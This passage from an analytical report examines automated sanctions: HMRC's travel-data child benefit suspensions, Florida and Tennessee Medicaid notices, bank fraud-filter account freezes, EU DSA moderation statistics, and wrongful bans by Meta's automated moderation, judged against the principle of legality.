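Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to parents who live in the United Kingdom. Some parents move abroad and keep claiming, and HMRC had no reliable way to find them. It asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against airline passenger data and identify those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed.

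HMRC's 2024 pilot went fairly well. Experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped anyone who evidently still had a job in Britain, about one match in eight. In 54 per cent of all the matches HMRC investigated, including those it dropped, the claimant was ineligible.

HMRC expanded the programme in August 2025, but the experienced staff weren't available, so it brought in temporary workers. It decided the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the process. As in the pilot, it suspended the benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

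Airlines collect the data before departure, so the records also include people who never travelled. One family's child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Other people flew out and came home by ferry, or flew from Northern Ireland and returned by road through the Irish Republic. Some claims were for children born after the supposed absence. For trips to most European countries, parents had to complete a 14-page form with 73 questions and send in bank statements and a medical summary to get their money back.

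By April 2026 HMRC had cleared 59 per cent of the suspended claims and found 38 per cent ineligible, with the rest unresolved. The share of eligible families may be somewhat lower than 59 per cent, because HMRC began letting parents confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. HMRC could have avoided many of the mistakes. When it later ran a simplified payroll check on the suspended claims, it cleared 5,327 of them, more than a fifth of the total, using records it had held all along.

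In practice, the computer's match largely determined whether a family lost its money, because HMRC had removed the check most likely to contradict it. HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, which was formally true because a member of staff suspended each payment.

The rule was public and clear enough for these families, who had never moved abroad. HMRC used absence from the flight data to detect possible emigration, and it accepted that parents could clear themselves by showing that they still lived in Britain. The principle of legality would have done little for these families, who needed HMRC to write to them before it suspended their benefits instead of when it did so.

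In HMRC's other child benefit checks, too, only about half of the people investigated are found to be ineligible. A check that is wrong half the time can be reasonable if HMRC questions the family before cutting off their income, but not if it cuts off the income first. Since March 2026, HMRC has given parents at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. It has also restored the early payroll check and added ferry and Channel Tunnel data. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. By April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each.

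### Unintelligible Medicaid letters

During the pandemic, American states had to keep almost everyone enrolled in Medicaid. When that requirement ended in March 2023, Florida resumed checking incomes and sent letters to people whose coverage it was ending. Families sued, and after a six-day trial, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued its *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) on January 6. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Medicaid notice battle heads to federal appeals court*, nearly 500,000 people were affected.

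*Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court held that the letters "border on the incomprehensible". The writers belong to an organisation that represented the families, but they quote the ruling at length. The letters used the heading "Medicaid" for several categories of coverage, so a reader might not know which one was ending. They didn't give the income the state had counted or the size of the household, which determines the income limit. Florida argued that people could ring its call centre, but the centre blocked 54 per cent of calls.

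Kimber Taylor's letter gave no reason. She had just had a baby, and the law protected her coverage and her son's regardless of her income. But the call centre told her she earned too much. She believed it and ended up with medical bills. Another mother, Jennifer V., learned only after hiring lawyers that the state might not have counted everyone in her large household. If her letter had stated the household size the state used, she could have spotted any mistake quickly.

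The court ordered Florida to put this kind of information in its letters: whose coverage is ending, the household size, the income counted, the category and the income limit. Until it did, the state could not end anyone's coverage in the affected groups for having too high an income. The state had called the wrongful terminations presented at trial "merely four cases out of four million". The judge found a significant risk of error throughout the process, but neither that finding nor the state's count is an error rate.

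An appeals court refused to suspend the order while it considered the case, according to the National Health Law Program's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*. Venkatasubban (2026) reports in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* that Florida fixed the letters within months of the order, after saying it couldn't. On November 4 the appeals court upheld the ruling, so the order remains in force.

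In August 2024 a federal court ruled for Tennessee Medicaid enrollees who had challenged the state's automated eligibility system, run by the consulting firm Deloitte. Grusin and Edwards (2024), in *Case Explainer*, describe flaws in the system and its notices, and barriers to hearings for people who had wrongly lost coverage. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2024), the enrollees also complained that the state did not always check whether people removed from one category of Medicaid qualified under another. The law required that check, so skipping it meant applying only part of the rule.

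Both cases were about due process. A finding that someone earns too much isn't a sanction, and the income limits were set out in public law. Still, it is harder here than elsewhere to separate an unclear letter from an unclear rule. The Florida court found that the state's public information was often contradictory and that people unfamiliar with the programme couldn't decipher it. A parent who can't find out which income limit applies to her family has little notice of the rule either.

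### Which harms legality would have prevented

| Case | Main failure | Other failures | Would legality have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No legal authority | Factual error | Yes, if someone had enforced it |
| MiDAS | Factual error | Penalties without due process | Mostly no |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Unclear rule on fraud | Disproportionate repayments | Partly |
| UK child benefit | Factual error | Suspension before any hearing | No |
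| Florida Medicaid | Unclear and incomplete notice of the decision | Factual error | Mostly no |
| Tennessee Medicaid | No proper notice of the decision | Required checks left out | Partly |

None of these cases was mainly about an unpublished rule. The limit in the *Ruiz* manual and the Arkansas care algorithm, which the state adopted without proper public notice, are better examples of that. But publishing the operating criteria might have shortened some of the disasters. If the Australian government had announced in 2015 that it would divide each person's annual income by 26, students with summer jobs could have explained the error. Publicity would have made the illegality much harder to overlook, though it might not have stopped the scheme, which continued despite Whiteford's warning in 2017 and the tribunal decisions.

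Because the programs were simple, investigators could identify exactly what had gone wrong. Robodebt's central mistake was a division, and HMRC's was a missing check. A learned model could contradict a published rule just as badly without any single line of code that an auditor could point to. These cases show that automated sanctions can go wrong without machine learning, but they provide little evidence of how often learned systems would make the same mistakes.

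These case reports also can't show how often automated benefit systems fail in general, because governments appoint royal commissions to study programs that have gone wrong. This selection probably also distorts the mix of failures, since a scandal depends on victims proving that the system was wrong, which they can do most easily when the rule is clear. If Michigan had applied a rule against "suspicious activity", it could have defended nearly all of its findings, and there might have been no scandal.

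## Case reports: bank accounts frozen by fraud filters

Banks usually need to act faster than welfare agencies, because a thief can empty an account within minutes. They tend to freeze money first and investigate afterwards, and they rely on automated filters to choose whose. Regulators have documented how two large American banks did this. In Thailand, a national search for stolen money led to freezes on so many small traders' accounts that people queued at cash machines.

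### Why most flagged customers can be innocent

A bank's fraud filter works much like the invented marketplace's software. It scores signals such as the size of a payment, the device that sent it, and whether the customer has paid that person before. If the score passes a threshold, the bank holds the payment or the whole account, and an employee is supposed to review the case. Simpler filters use a short list of warning flags instead of a score.

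Even an accurate filter can stop mostly honest people, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers, and 1,000 of them are moving stolen money this week. Its filter flags 90 per cent of the thieves and only 1 per cent of everyone else:

thieves flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

honest customers flagged: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

thieves as a share of everyone flagged: 900 ÷ 10,890 ≈ 8 per cent

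Eleven of every twelve flagged customers have done nothing wrong, even though the filter classifies 99 per cent of the bank's customers correctly. If a higher threshold cut false alarms tenfold but caught only 60 per cent of the thieves, the bank would still flag more honest customers (999) than thieves (600), and 400 thieves would get away instead of 100.

The review of flagged cases therefore matters a lot. If the filter flags 10,890 cases a week and employees can check only 2,500, the backlog grows by more than 8,000 a week. The bank can hire more staff, raise the threshold for flagging a case, or stop checking.

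### Bank of America's three indicators

Bank of America had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards. When a cardholder reported a theft from the card, staff might compare the theft's location with the person's habits, look at cash-machine footage, or contact the cardholder. Reports surged in the summer of 2020, the first of the pandemic, and that year the bank stopped making these checks. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes what the bank did next.

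From September 28, 2020, the bank ran each report of theft through a new filter with three indicators, which the CFPB didn't name in its findings. If a report matched any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no theft had happened and froze the account. People who had reported losing some of their money then lost access to the rest, and the bank refused new benefit payments into frozen accounts.

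The bank had reason to know that the filter would catch honest people. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". By June 2021 it had used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 reports from customers whom the CFPB classed as wrongly refused. The CFPB did not say how many reports the filter rejected correctly, so we can't calculate the filter's error rate from this number.

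Freezes lasted weeks and sometimes months, and some cardholders faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of their cars. In California, the bank sent cardholders letters alleging fraudulent or suspicious activity without mentioning the freeze. From December, it sent a second letter about the freeze several days after freezing the account, but some people never got one. To recover their money, cardholders generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment agency, which in August 2020 answered and resolved 1 per cent of its calls. The bank made exceptions for people whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the media. Similarly, the journalist in the Instagram case got a proper review through acquaintances at Meta.

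As in Michigan, the rule was clear, and what was missing was evidence that people had broken it.

The bank came closer to violating the principle of legality when it ran the filter over more than 11,000 reports it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. It had told these customers their claims were settled, then decided them again by a cruder test. The CFPB called this abusive because the customers had no way to protect themselves. The bank had not changed the rule, so this wasn't retroactive law in the strict sense. Fuller's argument about justified expectations explains what was wrong with it better than the classic principle does.

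The CFPB also found that freezing accounts on the filter's result alone was unfair, and that the bank had broken a federal law requiring a reasonable investigation. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to the legal site JD Supra. It had to pay $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It also had to repay the money customers had reported stolen, add a lump sum for the time they couldn't access their accounts, and let people claim for larger losses. The CFPB expected this redress to cost hundreds of millions of dollars more, The Wealth Advisor reported. The bank may no longer freeze an unemployment card solely because of an automated filter.

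### A million customers at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo froze too much money even though employees reviewed the accounts its software flagged for suspect deposits. A second CFPB *Consent Order* (2022) covers this practice from at least 2011 to October 2016. If the bank believed after review that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the entire account and the customer's other accounts too. A single suspect cheque could therefore cut a customer off from wages and savings that nobody had questioned.

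Wells Fargo froze the accounts of more than a million customers. They waited an average of at least two weeks before the bank closed their accounts and returned their money. Wells Fargo agreed to pay them over $160 million, or roughly $160 each. The CFPB's press summary blamed "a faulty automated filter", which attributes more of the problem to the software than the order does. Some of the deposits were presumably fraudulent, so not every freeze was a false positive.

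The CFPB objected mainly that the freeze was disproportionate, because Wells Fargo could have held the suspect deposit and left the rest of the money alone. The order now requires it to do so where that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. A clearer rule about deposits would have done little for someone who had paid in a genuine cheque.

### Thailand's hunt for mule accounts

A mule account is one that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. A 2025 Thai decree requires banks to suspend transactions linked to suspected mule accounts while the authorities trace the money. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) quotes Daranee Saeju of Thailand's central bank as saying that victims take about 20 hours on average to notice and report a scam. By then the money has passed through many accounts, so officials "have to cast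 a wide net".

Police explained in The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025) that scammers had also begun buying goods from honest online vendors with stolen money and reselling them for cash. This left the vendors holding the proceeds of a crime. Police added that banks automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources. A week of good sales at an electrical appliance shop can fit that pattern, as it did for the seller of sewing machines.

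Thai banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between September 7 and 11, 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Complaints spread online, and food stalls put up signs refusing bank transfers. Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed that month's unusual cash withdrawals to fear of the freezes.

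Nobody has published a reliable count of the innocent people whose accounts were frozen. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases and released 11 accounts. Nation Thailand reported that most of the others had a direct link to the money trail, but in Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025), Daranee attributed the low number of releases to "verification limitations". Even a direct link is weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent vendor whom a scammer paid with stolen money has one too.

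The digital ministry insisted that these were not freezes. In Nation Thailand's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025), its permanent secretary said that banks were holding only the suspect amount and that customers could still use the rest of the account. That would be much milder than what Wells Fargo did. But sometimes police ordered a bank to hold more than the account contained, and the customer saw a negative balance.

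Within days, the authorities promised to release cleared accounts within four hours, or one working day at most, and to text customers the same night with details of the suspension and what to do about it. The campaign continued, and between October 2025 and June 2026 Thailand closed more than 351,000 accounts that it classed as mules, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). Thairath Online reports that since March 2026 the government has also had formal criteria for declaring people to be involved in technology crime and for removing the names of those it clears.

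### Why banks often give no reasons

Sometimes the law forbids a bank to explain why it froze an account. Money-laundering laws require banks to report suspicious customers to the authorities. They also prohibit letting the customer find out, known as "tipping off", so that a launderer can't move the money before the police can act. An American bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. In Britain, a bank employee who reveals such a report can commit a crime if doing so is likely to harm an investigation.

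These duties keep the report confidential, but they also encourage banks to say little about other freezes. If a bank explained every freeze except those it had reported, customers who got no explanation could work out that they had been reported. It is safer to tell everyone equally little, so someone whose new phone triggered the filter may get the same uninformative letter as a suspected launderer.

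Tipping-off duties restrict what a bank can tell a customer about a decision to freeze their account, but they don't prevent it from publishing the rule it applies. For example, its terms can say that it will hold payments it suspects are stolen, even if it keeps its detection method secret.

Contracts are the other reason customers get no explanation. Until recently, a British bank could close an open-ended account on two months' notice if the contract allowed it, and payment law did not require the bank to say why, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025). The Treasury had evidence that customers were unlikely to understand why they had lost their accounts.

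### Written reasons in Britain

HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* now require banks to give 90 days' notice before closing an account if the customer entered into the contract on or after April 28, 2026. The bank must explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain, including to the Financial Ombudsman Service where the customer has that right. The government expects the change to cost payment companies £76.1 million over ten years.

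The exceptions matter for anyone whom a fraud filter flags. A bank owes no notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account for a serious crime. In an earlier draft, the Treasury required a reasonable *belief*, but it lowered the standard after the industry objected that this would be too hard to meet. A bank also owes no notice if it can't complete the identity checks that money-laundering law requires. A customer who harasses staff gets reasons promptly but not 90 days' notice. Any conflicting legal duty, which would include a duty not to tip off the customer, overrides the new requirements.

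A customer whom a bank wrongly suspects of fraud may get neither the three months' notice nor the written explanation that a customer gets when the bank has stopped serving small charities. The old rule of two months' notice without reasons still applies to accounts opened before the cut-off date, so most existing customers don't yet get the longer notice or the explanation.

The regulations also apply only to closures, so they do not help a customer whose account is frozen but still open. An older British rule requires a bank to give reasons when it blocks a card, again with exceptions for security and other laws. The reform improves due process, but neither rule limits the grounds on which a bank may close an account, and a bank's own terms can remain as vague as before.

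### American policy on "debanking"

US policy since 2025 has addressed a different complaint, that banks drop customers because of their politics or an unpopular trade. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance to banks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). A rule in force since June 9, 2026 bars the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation from pressing banks to close accounts on such grounds. The rule binds only the regulators. Banks do not have to serve any particular customer and may still consider their own reputation, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

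In October 2026 the OCC went further and criticised the banks themselves. After reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and some 420,000 pages of documents, it found that the nine largest national banks had all had policies that may have denied people services because of their beliefs or lawful businesses. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) reports the OCC's complaint that these policies "lacked clear standards and objective, risk-based criteria", and that some of them were not public. This is an argument from legality, made by a regulator against private companies. The head of the OCC spoke of "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination, a stronger claim than the finding that the policies may have denied people services.

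The CFPB has also promised to act, although Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that it may run into the limits of its authority. These measures do little for a customer whose only problem is a deposit that a filter flagged as unusual. They are also hard to reconcile with the same administration's immigration policies. In June, Berry (2026) reported in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers had recently had their accounts abruptly closed, and that experts thought banks were responding to those policies.

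### Precaution or penalty

Banks almost always describe a freeze as a precaution, and whether that is true depends largely on what ends it. Bank of America tried two measures with the same filter. Until March 2021 it froze accounts, and most Californians could get their money only through an agency that hardly answered its phones. After that it blocked the card instead. A block also stopped every transaction, but cardholders could get the card working again by proving their identity to the bank. A precaution should end this way, once the doubt is resolved. At Wells Fargo the typical freeze ended with the bank closing the account. Even though the customer got the money back, that looks more like a penalty for having come under suspicion.

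If a freeze really is a precaution, part of the principle of legality no longer applies. The bank doesn't have to show that the customer broke a clear rule, because it is responding to danger rather than guilt. A Thai food vendor can't tell whether a diner is paying with stolen money, so she couldn't have avoided the freeze by following a published rule. Non-retroactivity also matters less. A bank may reasonably use a filter installed today to hold a payment that arrived yesterday, but this doesn't justify taking back money from claims it has already settled.

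Banks should still publish their grounds for freezing an account. A rule such as "We may hold a payment for up to seven days if we suspect that it was stolen" gives a thief almost no help. Traders who read it know to keep some cash in reserve, and an ombudsman can judge the bank's conduct against it.

A time limit probably does more good than any other requirement, because it forces a bank to take responsibility for its false positives. The hypothetical bank that flags 10,890 customers a week and can review 2,500 would have to release more than 8,000 of them unchecked after seven days, unless it hired staff or raised its threshold. Nearly 700 of those released would be thieves. Thailand addresses this problem by allowing police to hold the money for longer if they find evidence and obtain a formal seizure order.

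A bank may need to delay its explanation, but it should eventually give one. The British regulations remove the duty to explain a closure when the bank suspects serious crime. They could have postponed that duty until the danger had passed. Once a bank has cleared a customer, it could usually tell her which payment caused the problem without revealing whether it had reported her to anyone. She could then explain to her landlord why the rent was late.

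## Data on automated moderation in use

Inquiries and enforcement orders show how particular systems failed, but not how often automated sanctions go wrong in ordinary use. Online platforms publish far more data on this question than banks or welfare agencies do, mainly because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report their moderation decisions to a public database and release figures on appeals. Most of these decisions concern posts and product listings, and bans are often hard to identify in the data.

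### Twenty-one million decisions a day

Each entry in the database is a shortened copy of the statement of reasons that a platform must give the user under Article 17. As Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) explain in *Trading nuance for scale?*, an entry includes the kind of restriction, the ground for it and any use of automation, but not the content itself. A researcher can learn that a platform removed a video for breaking its terms, but can't watch the video to check whether it broke them.

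In early September 2026 the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. That share is a poor guide to bans on social media, because a few marketplaces supply most of the volume. Maynard, in *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, notes that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, and each delisted product counts as much as a banned person.

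In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of these decisions enforced rules that the companies had written themselves, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A principle of legality that applied only to breaches of statute would therefore cover almost none of these decisions.

The violation that platforms reported most often in those 180 days was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Platforms have used catch-all labels heavily since the database began. An earlier one, "scope of platform service", covered age limits, banned goods, nudity and much else. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) compared how often eight social media platforms used this label in the database's first 100 days and in 100 days about a year later. Its average share fell only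 slightly, from 43 to 41 per cent. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less in the second period, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more.

On May 10, 2024, a month before the European elections, TikTok suspended a large batch of accounts. In its statements, it said little more than that the accounts fell outside the scope of the service and broke the community guidelines. Shahi and colleagues, who were looking for signs of election interference, couldn't tell whether the suspensions were related to it.

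Because platforms habitually use catch-all labels, it is impossible to tell from the database's 3.8 billion decisions whether most sanctions rest on clear or vague rules. A platform could cite an exact clause to the user and still choose "other" on the Commission's form, so the label doesn't prove that the user got a vague explanation, let alone that the rule was vague.

### Two sets of books

Since the second half of 2025, platforms have also had to write their own transparency reports to a common EU template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presented this as a way to check the reports against the database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made this check for the eight largest social media platforms. They compared the number of actions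 that each platform took on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, which should be the same in the reports and the database.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
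| X | None | 20.9 million |

The entries on automation are no more reliable. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its statements as fully automated. Meta marked none of its 237 million that way, although its reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its statements as manual but also reported acting on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. The overall figure of 43 per cent therefore depends partly on how each company interprets "automated".

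Bans are recorded especially badly. More than three-quarters of Meta's statements list the content type as "other" and note that the item was an account. Many of these accounts were presumably fake, but it is awkward that a platform's harshest sanction is recorded under "other".

Under the new template, platforms must also report how accurate their automated moderation is. The most useful measure is precision, the share of flagged items that broke a rule. Facebook reported 96 per cent, Instagram 97 per cent and YouTube 86 per cent for users' content. If Facebook's figure held for all 172 million actions in its report, which covers six months in the EU, nearly 7 million of them were false positives.

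Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100 per cent. Like the invented bank's 99 per cent, this figure counts all the innocent cases that the software correctly left alone, and there are so many of them that rounding hides the mistakes. Meta's worldwide figure has the same weakness. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion items, the upper limit would be 200 million wrongful removals in three months. The true number may be far lower, but the figure doesn't show what share of removals are wrong, which is what someone whose post has disappeared wants to know.

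### What a reversal rate measures

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found a higher rate in the largest platforms' combined reports for the second half of 2025, when they reversed their decisions in 39 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate was 93.5 per cent at the clothing marketplace SHEIN, 46 per cent at TikTok and under 10 per cent at YouTube.

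This rate, which Maynard calls "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate", is not a close measure of how often platforms err, because people choose whether to appeal and platforms differ in how well they review appeals. In a simplified hypothetical example, two platforms each ban 10,000 people and never reverse a correct ban.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 10,000 | 10,000 |
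| Wrongful bans | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Appeals by wrongly banned users | 500 | 300 |
| Appeals by correctly banned users | 500 | 700 |
| Bans reversed | 450 | 150 |
| Reversal rate (reversals ÷ appeals) | 45% | 15% |
| Error rate (wrongful bans ÷ bans) | 10% | 30% |

Platform B makes three times as many mistakes as Platform A but has a third of its reversal rate, so ranking them by reversal rate would wrongly put B ahead. B's rate is low because its notices are so uninformative that most wrongly banned users give up, and its reviewers miss half of the mistakes that reach them.

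YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that its reviewers are reluctant to overrule them, or that it receives many hopeless complaints. Some evidence supports the last explanation. Platforms are allowed to stop handling complaints from people who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones, and YouTube received about 7 million complaints and imposed 1.5 million suspensions of this kind in the same half-year. SHEIN's high rate may partly reflect sellers who got their listings back by supplying a missing document, in which case the original removal wasn't necessarily wrong.

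Reversals can still give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions and reported 258.7 million actions under its terms. If the reversals were justified, at least 2.7 per cent of the actions were wrong, not counting mistakes that nobody appealed. TikTok's reported precision of 97.6 per cent would imply only 6.2 million false positives, fewer than it reversed. The comparison is loose, since people can also complain that a platform left a post up, but it suggests that TikTok's precision figure is too high.

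### Account bans that nobody outside could review

Few users who lose an internal appeal in the EU take the dispute to an out-of-court body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Of those decided, 85.5 per cent went against the platform, whereas the Commission reports 52 per cent for the first half of the year.

Default decisions are a more likely explanation than users' cases becoming that much stronger in six months. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), 72 per cent of its roughly 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 were defaults. Where its staff could look at the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. With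 defaults included, platforms lost 88 per cent of the cases, so the 85.5 per cent across all the bodies probably consists largely of defaults too.

Appeals against bans fared worst. Users sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions. Over 5,000 fell within its remit, but it could review fewer than 150. The centre reports that Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Sometimes platforms said they couldn't find the post that had led to the ban, and sometimes they sent only the short biography from the user's profile. A user who wins by default gets a letter in their favour, but the platform doesn't have to restore the account.

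The centre overturned 35 per cent of the few suspensions it did review. Like the other figures, this is not an error rate, and platforms may have found the evidence more readily where the breach was plain. A proper review compares the post with a rule, as the reviewers could do in two TikTok cases. A Dutch user had praised throwing a brick into somebody's flat, and the centre agreed that this broke the rule on inciting violence. A Romanian user had lost an account for hate speech, but the centre found that the post didn't degrade anybody from a protected group, and TikTok accepted its decision. In thousands of Meta cases the reviewers had no post, so they couldn't tell whether the user had broken a clear rule, an unclear one or none.

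### Meta's new tools

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are based on large language models. Meta said that in early tests the tools had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. It said they had also stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a new password and edits to the profile, each of which looks harmless alone. The seller of sewing machines lost her account over a similar combination, so this kind of detection can be dangerous as well as valuable.

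Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts, and that its Community Standards "aren't changing". The second promise covers only the published rules, which a language model may apply differently from the classifier or contractor it replaces. Some months later, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including people who had worked on these decisions.

On July 21 the New York Times reported on five accounts that Meta had banned. One belonged to Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal. According to Notebookcheck, Meta told her that she had broken its rules on fraud and deception but never told her which post was the problem. Another belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Meta accused her of sharing child exploitation material. According to 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026),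 a Chinese summary of the Times article, Meta notified her that its technology had found that her account, or activity on it, didn't follow the rules, and had taken action as a result. Rodney searched the group's photo archive for anything that might have triggered the ban. Then she remembered that Meta had warned her about logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta.

After the newspaper asked about the five accounts, Meta investigated and concluded that it had banned two by mistake, including Hanson's, and one for good reason. Hackers had taken over the other two, including Rodney's. Meta restored those two but maintained that it had been right to ban them, because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. That is a defensible description of how Rodney's account was used, but not of her own conduct. Meta may therefore not count her months without an account as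 a mistake in its statistics.

Journalists look for people with a grievance, so two wrongful bans out of five is not an error rate either. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays the reply that Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts gave the newspaper. He said that the new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10 per cent more violations, and that older tools had made all five bans. If older tools made the wrongful bans, the natural comparison is between new tools and old, but Roberts compared the new tools with people. The percentages are also relative, so 13 per cent fewer mistakes could mean 87 for every 100,000 decisions instead of 100, or 8,700 instead of 10,000. If cheaper review lets Meta judge twice as many accounts, the number of wrongful bans could rise even as the rate falls.

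### Told of a breach, but not which one

More complaints followed from outside the United States. In August, *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn’t know why* (Foran, 2026) described how Laetitia Van Ruymbeke lost an account she had kept for 16 years. Meta told her that something she had posted violated its community guidelines, but nobody there could say what. An email from a "Meta Pro Team" then told her that Meta had acknowledged an error with her account but that the decision was final.

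*Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports on Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. In May he found that the Instagram accounts for his podcast and for a project that lends equipment to queer and trans artists were gone, because Meta had banned the Facebook account they were linked to. The email about the ban gave no specific reason. When he clicked the appeal link, he saw a message that Meta was checking his documents, though he hadn't sent any. PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg-based platform for artists, also lost its Instagram page without being given an explicit reason. Its founder, Ann Austin, paid for a subscription that promises access to human support staff, but she reached a person only once, and that person couldn't help.

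Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons as the Digital Services Act requires, but it didn't say whether a human reviews every appeal, which she had also asked. She attributes the bans partly to the systems Meta announced in March. That is plausible, but the users' reports don't show whether new or old tools were responsible. Michael McConnell of the Oversight Board, which had criticised Meta's account bans in June, called such cases "not only inexplicable: unexplained", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

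The evidence doesn't show that all of these cases were failures of legality. Hanson's ban was a mistake under a clear rule. Van Ruymbeke and Soza Martínez may also have been banned by mistake, or they may have broken a rule too vague for anyone to follow. No one can tell which without knowing what rule Meta applied, so poor notice of the decision hides any failure of legality.

### Fewer mistakes under an unclear rule

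If Meta's new tools are better than its staff, how much this helps a user depends on the rule. In December 2025 a Czech photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe after Facebook removed an artistic nude. Meta's rules allowed such a picture if the nipples were blurred, and the photographer had blurred them. The rule was precise enough to follow, and anyone who looked at the picture could see that Meta had misapplied it, so a more accurate model would have solved the photographer's whole problem. Meta restored the photograph in March.

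A hypothetical platform forbids "low-quality promotion", and its policy team privately decides that this includes posting the same discount code more than three times a week. Staff applying this unpublished test get 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A model gets 87 wrong, or 13 per cent fewer. If the model replaces the staff, a baker who posts her code five times a week is more likely to lose her account, and the company records her ban as a correct decision. She is no more likely than before to know what to avoid, so publishing the limit would help her more than any improvement in the model.

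The improvement still makes enforcement less arbitrary, and a test that a company applies consistently is easier to write down and publish. But comparing AI with staff can't measure how clear the rules are to users, because both work from internal instructions that users never see. To measure clarity, a company would have to show people the published rule and a sample of real posts, and count how often they correctly predict the decision.

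## Experiments and surveys on people who are told the rules

The planning argument for legality depends on people being able to use a rule once they know it. Researchers can test part of this by showing a rule to some people and not others, then comparing what they do. The comparison is most reliable when researchers choose at random who sees the rule. Many studies instead compare people who happened to read the rules or get an explanation with people who didn't, and the first group may have been more careful to begin with.

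### Randomised experiments on showing people the rules

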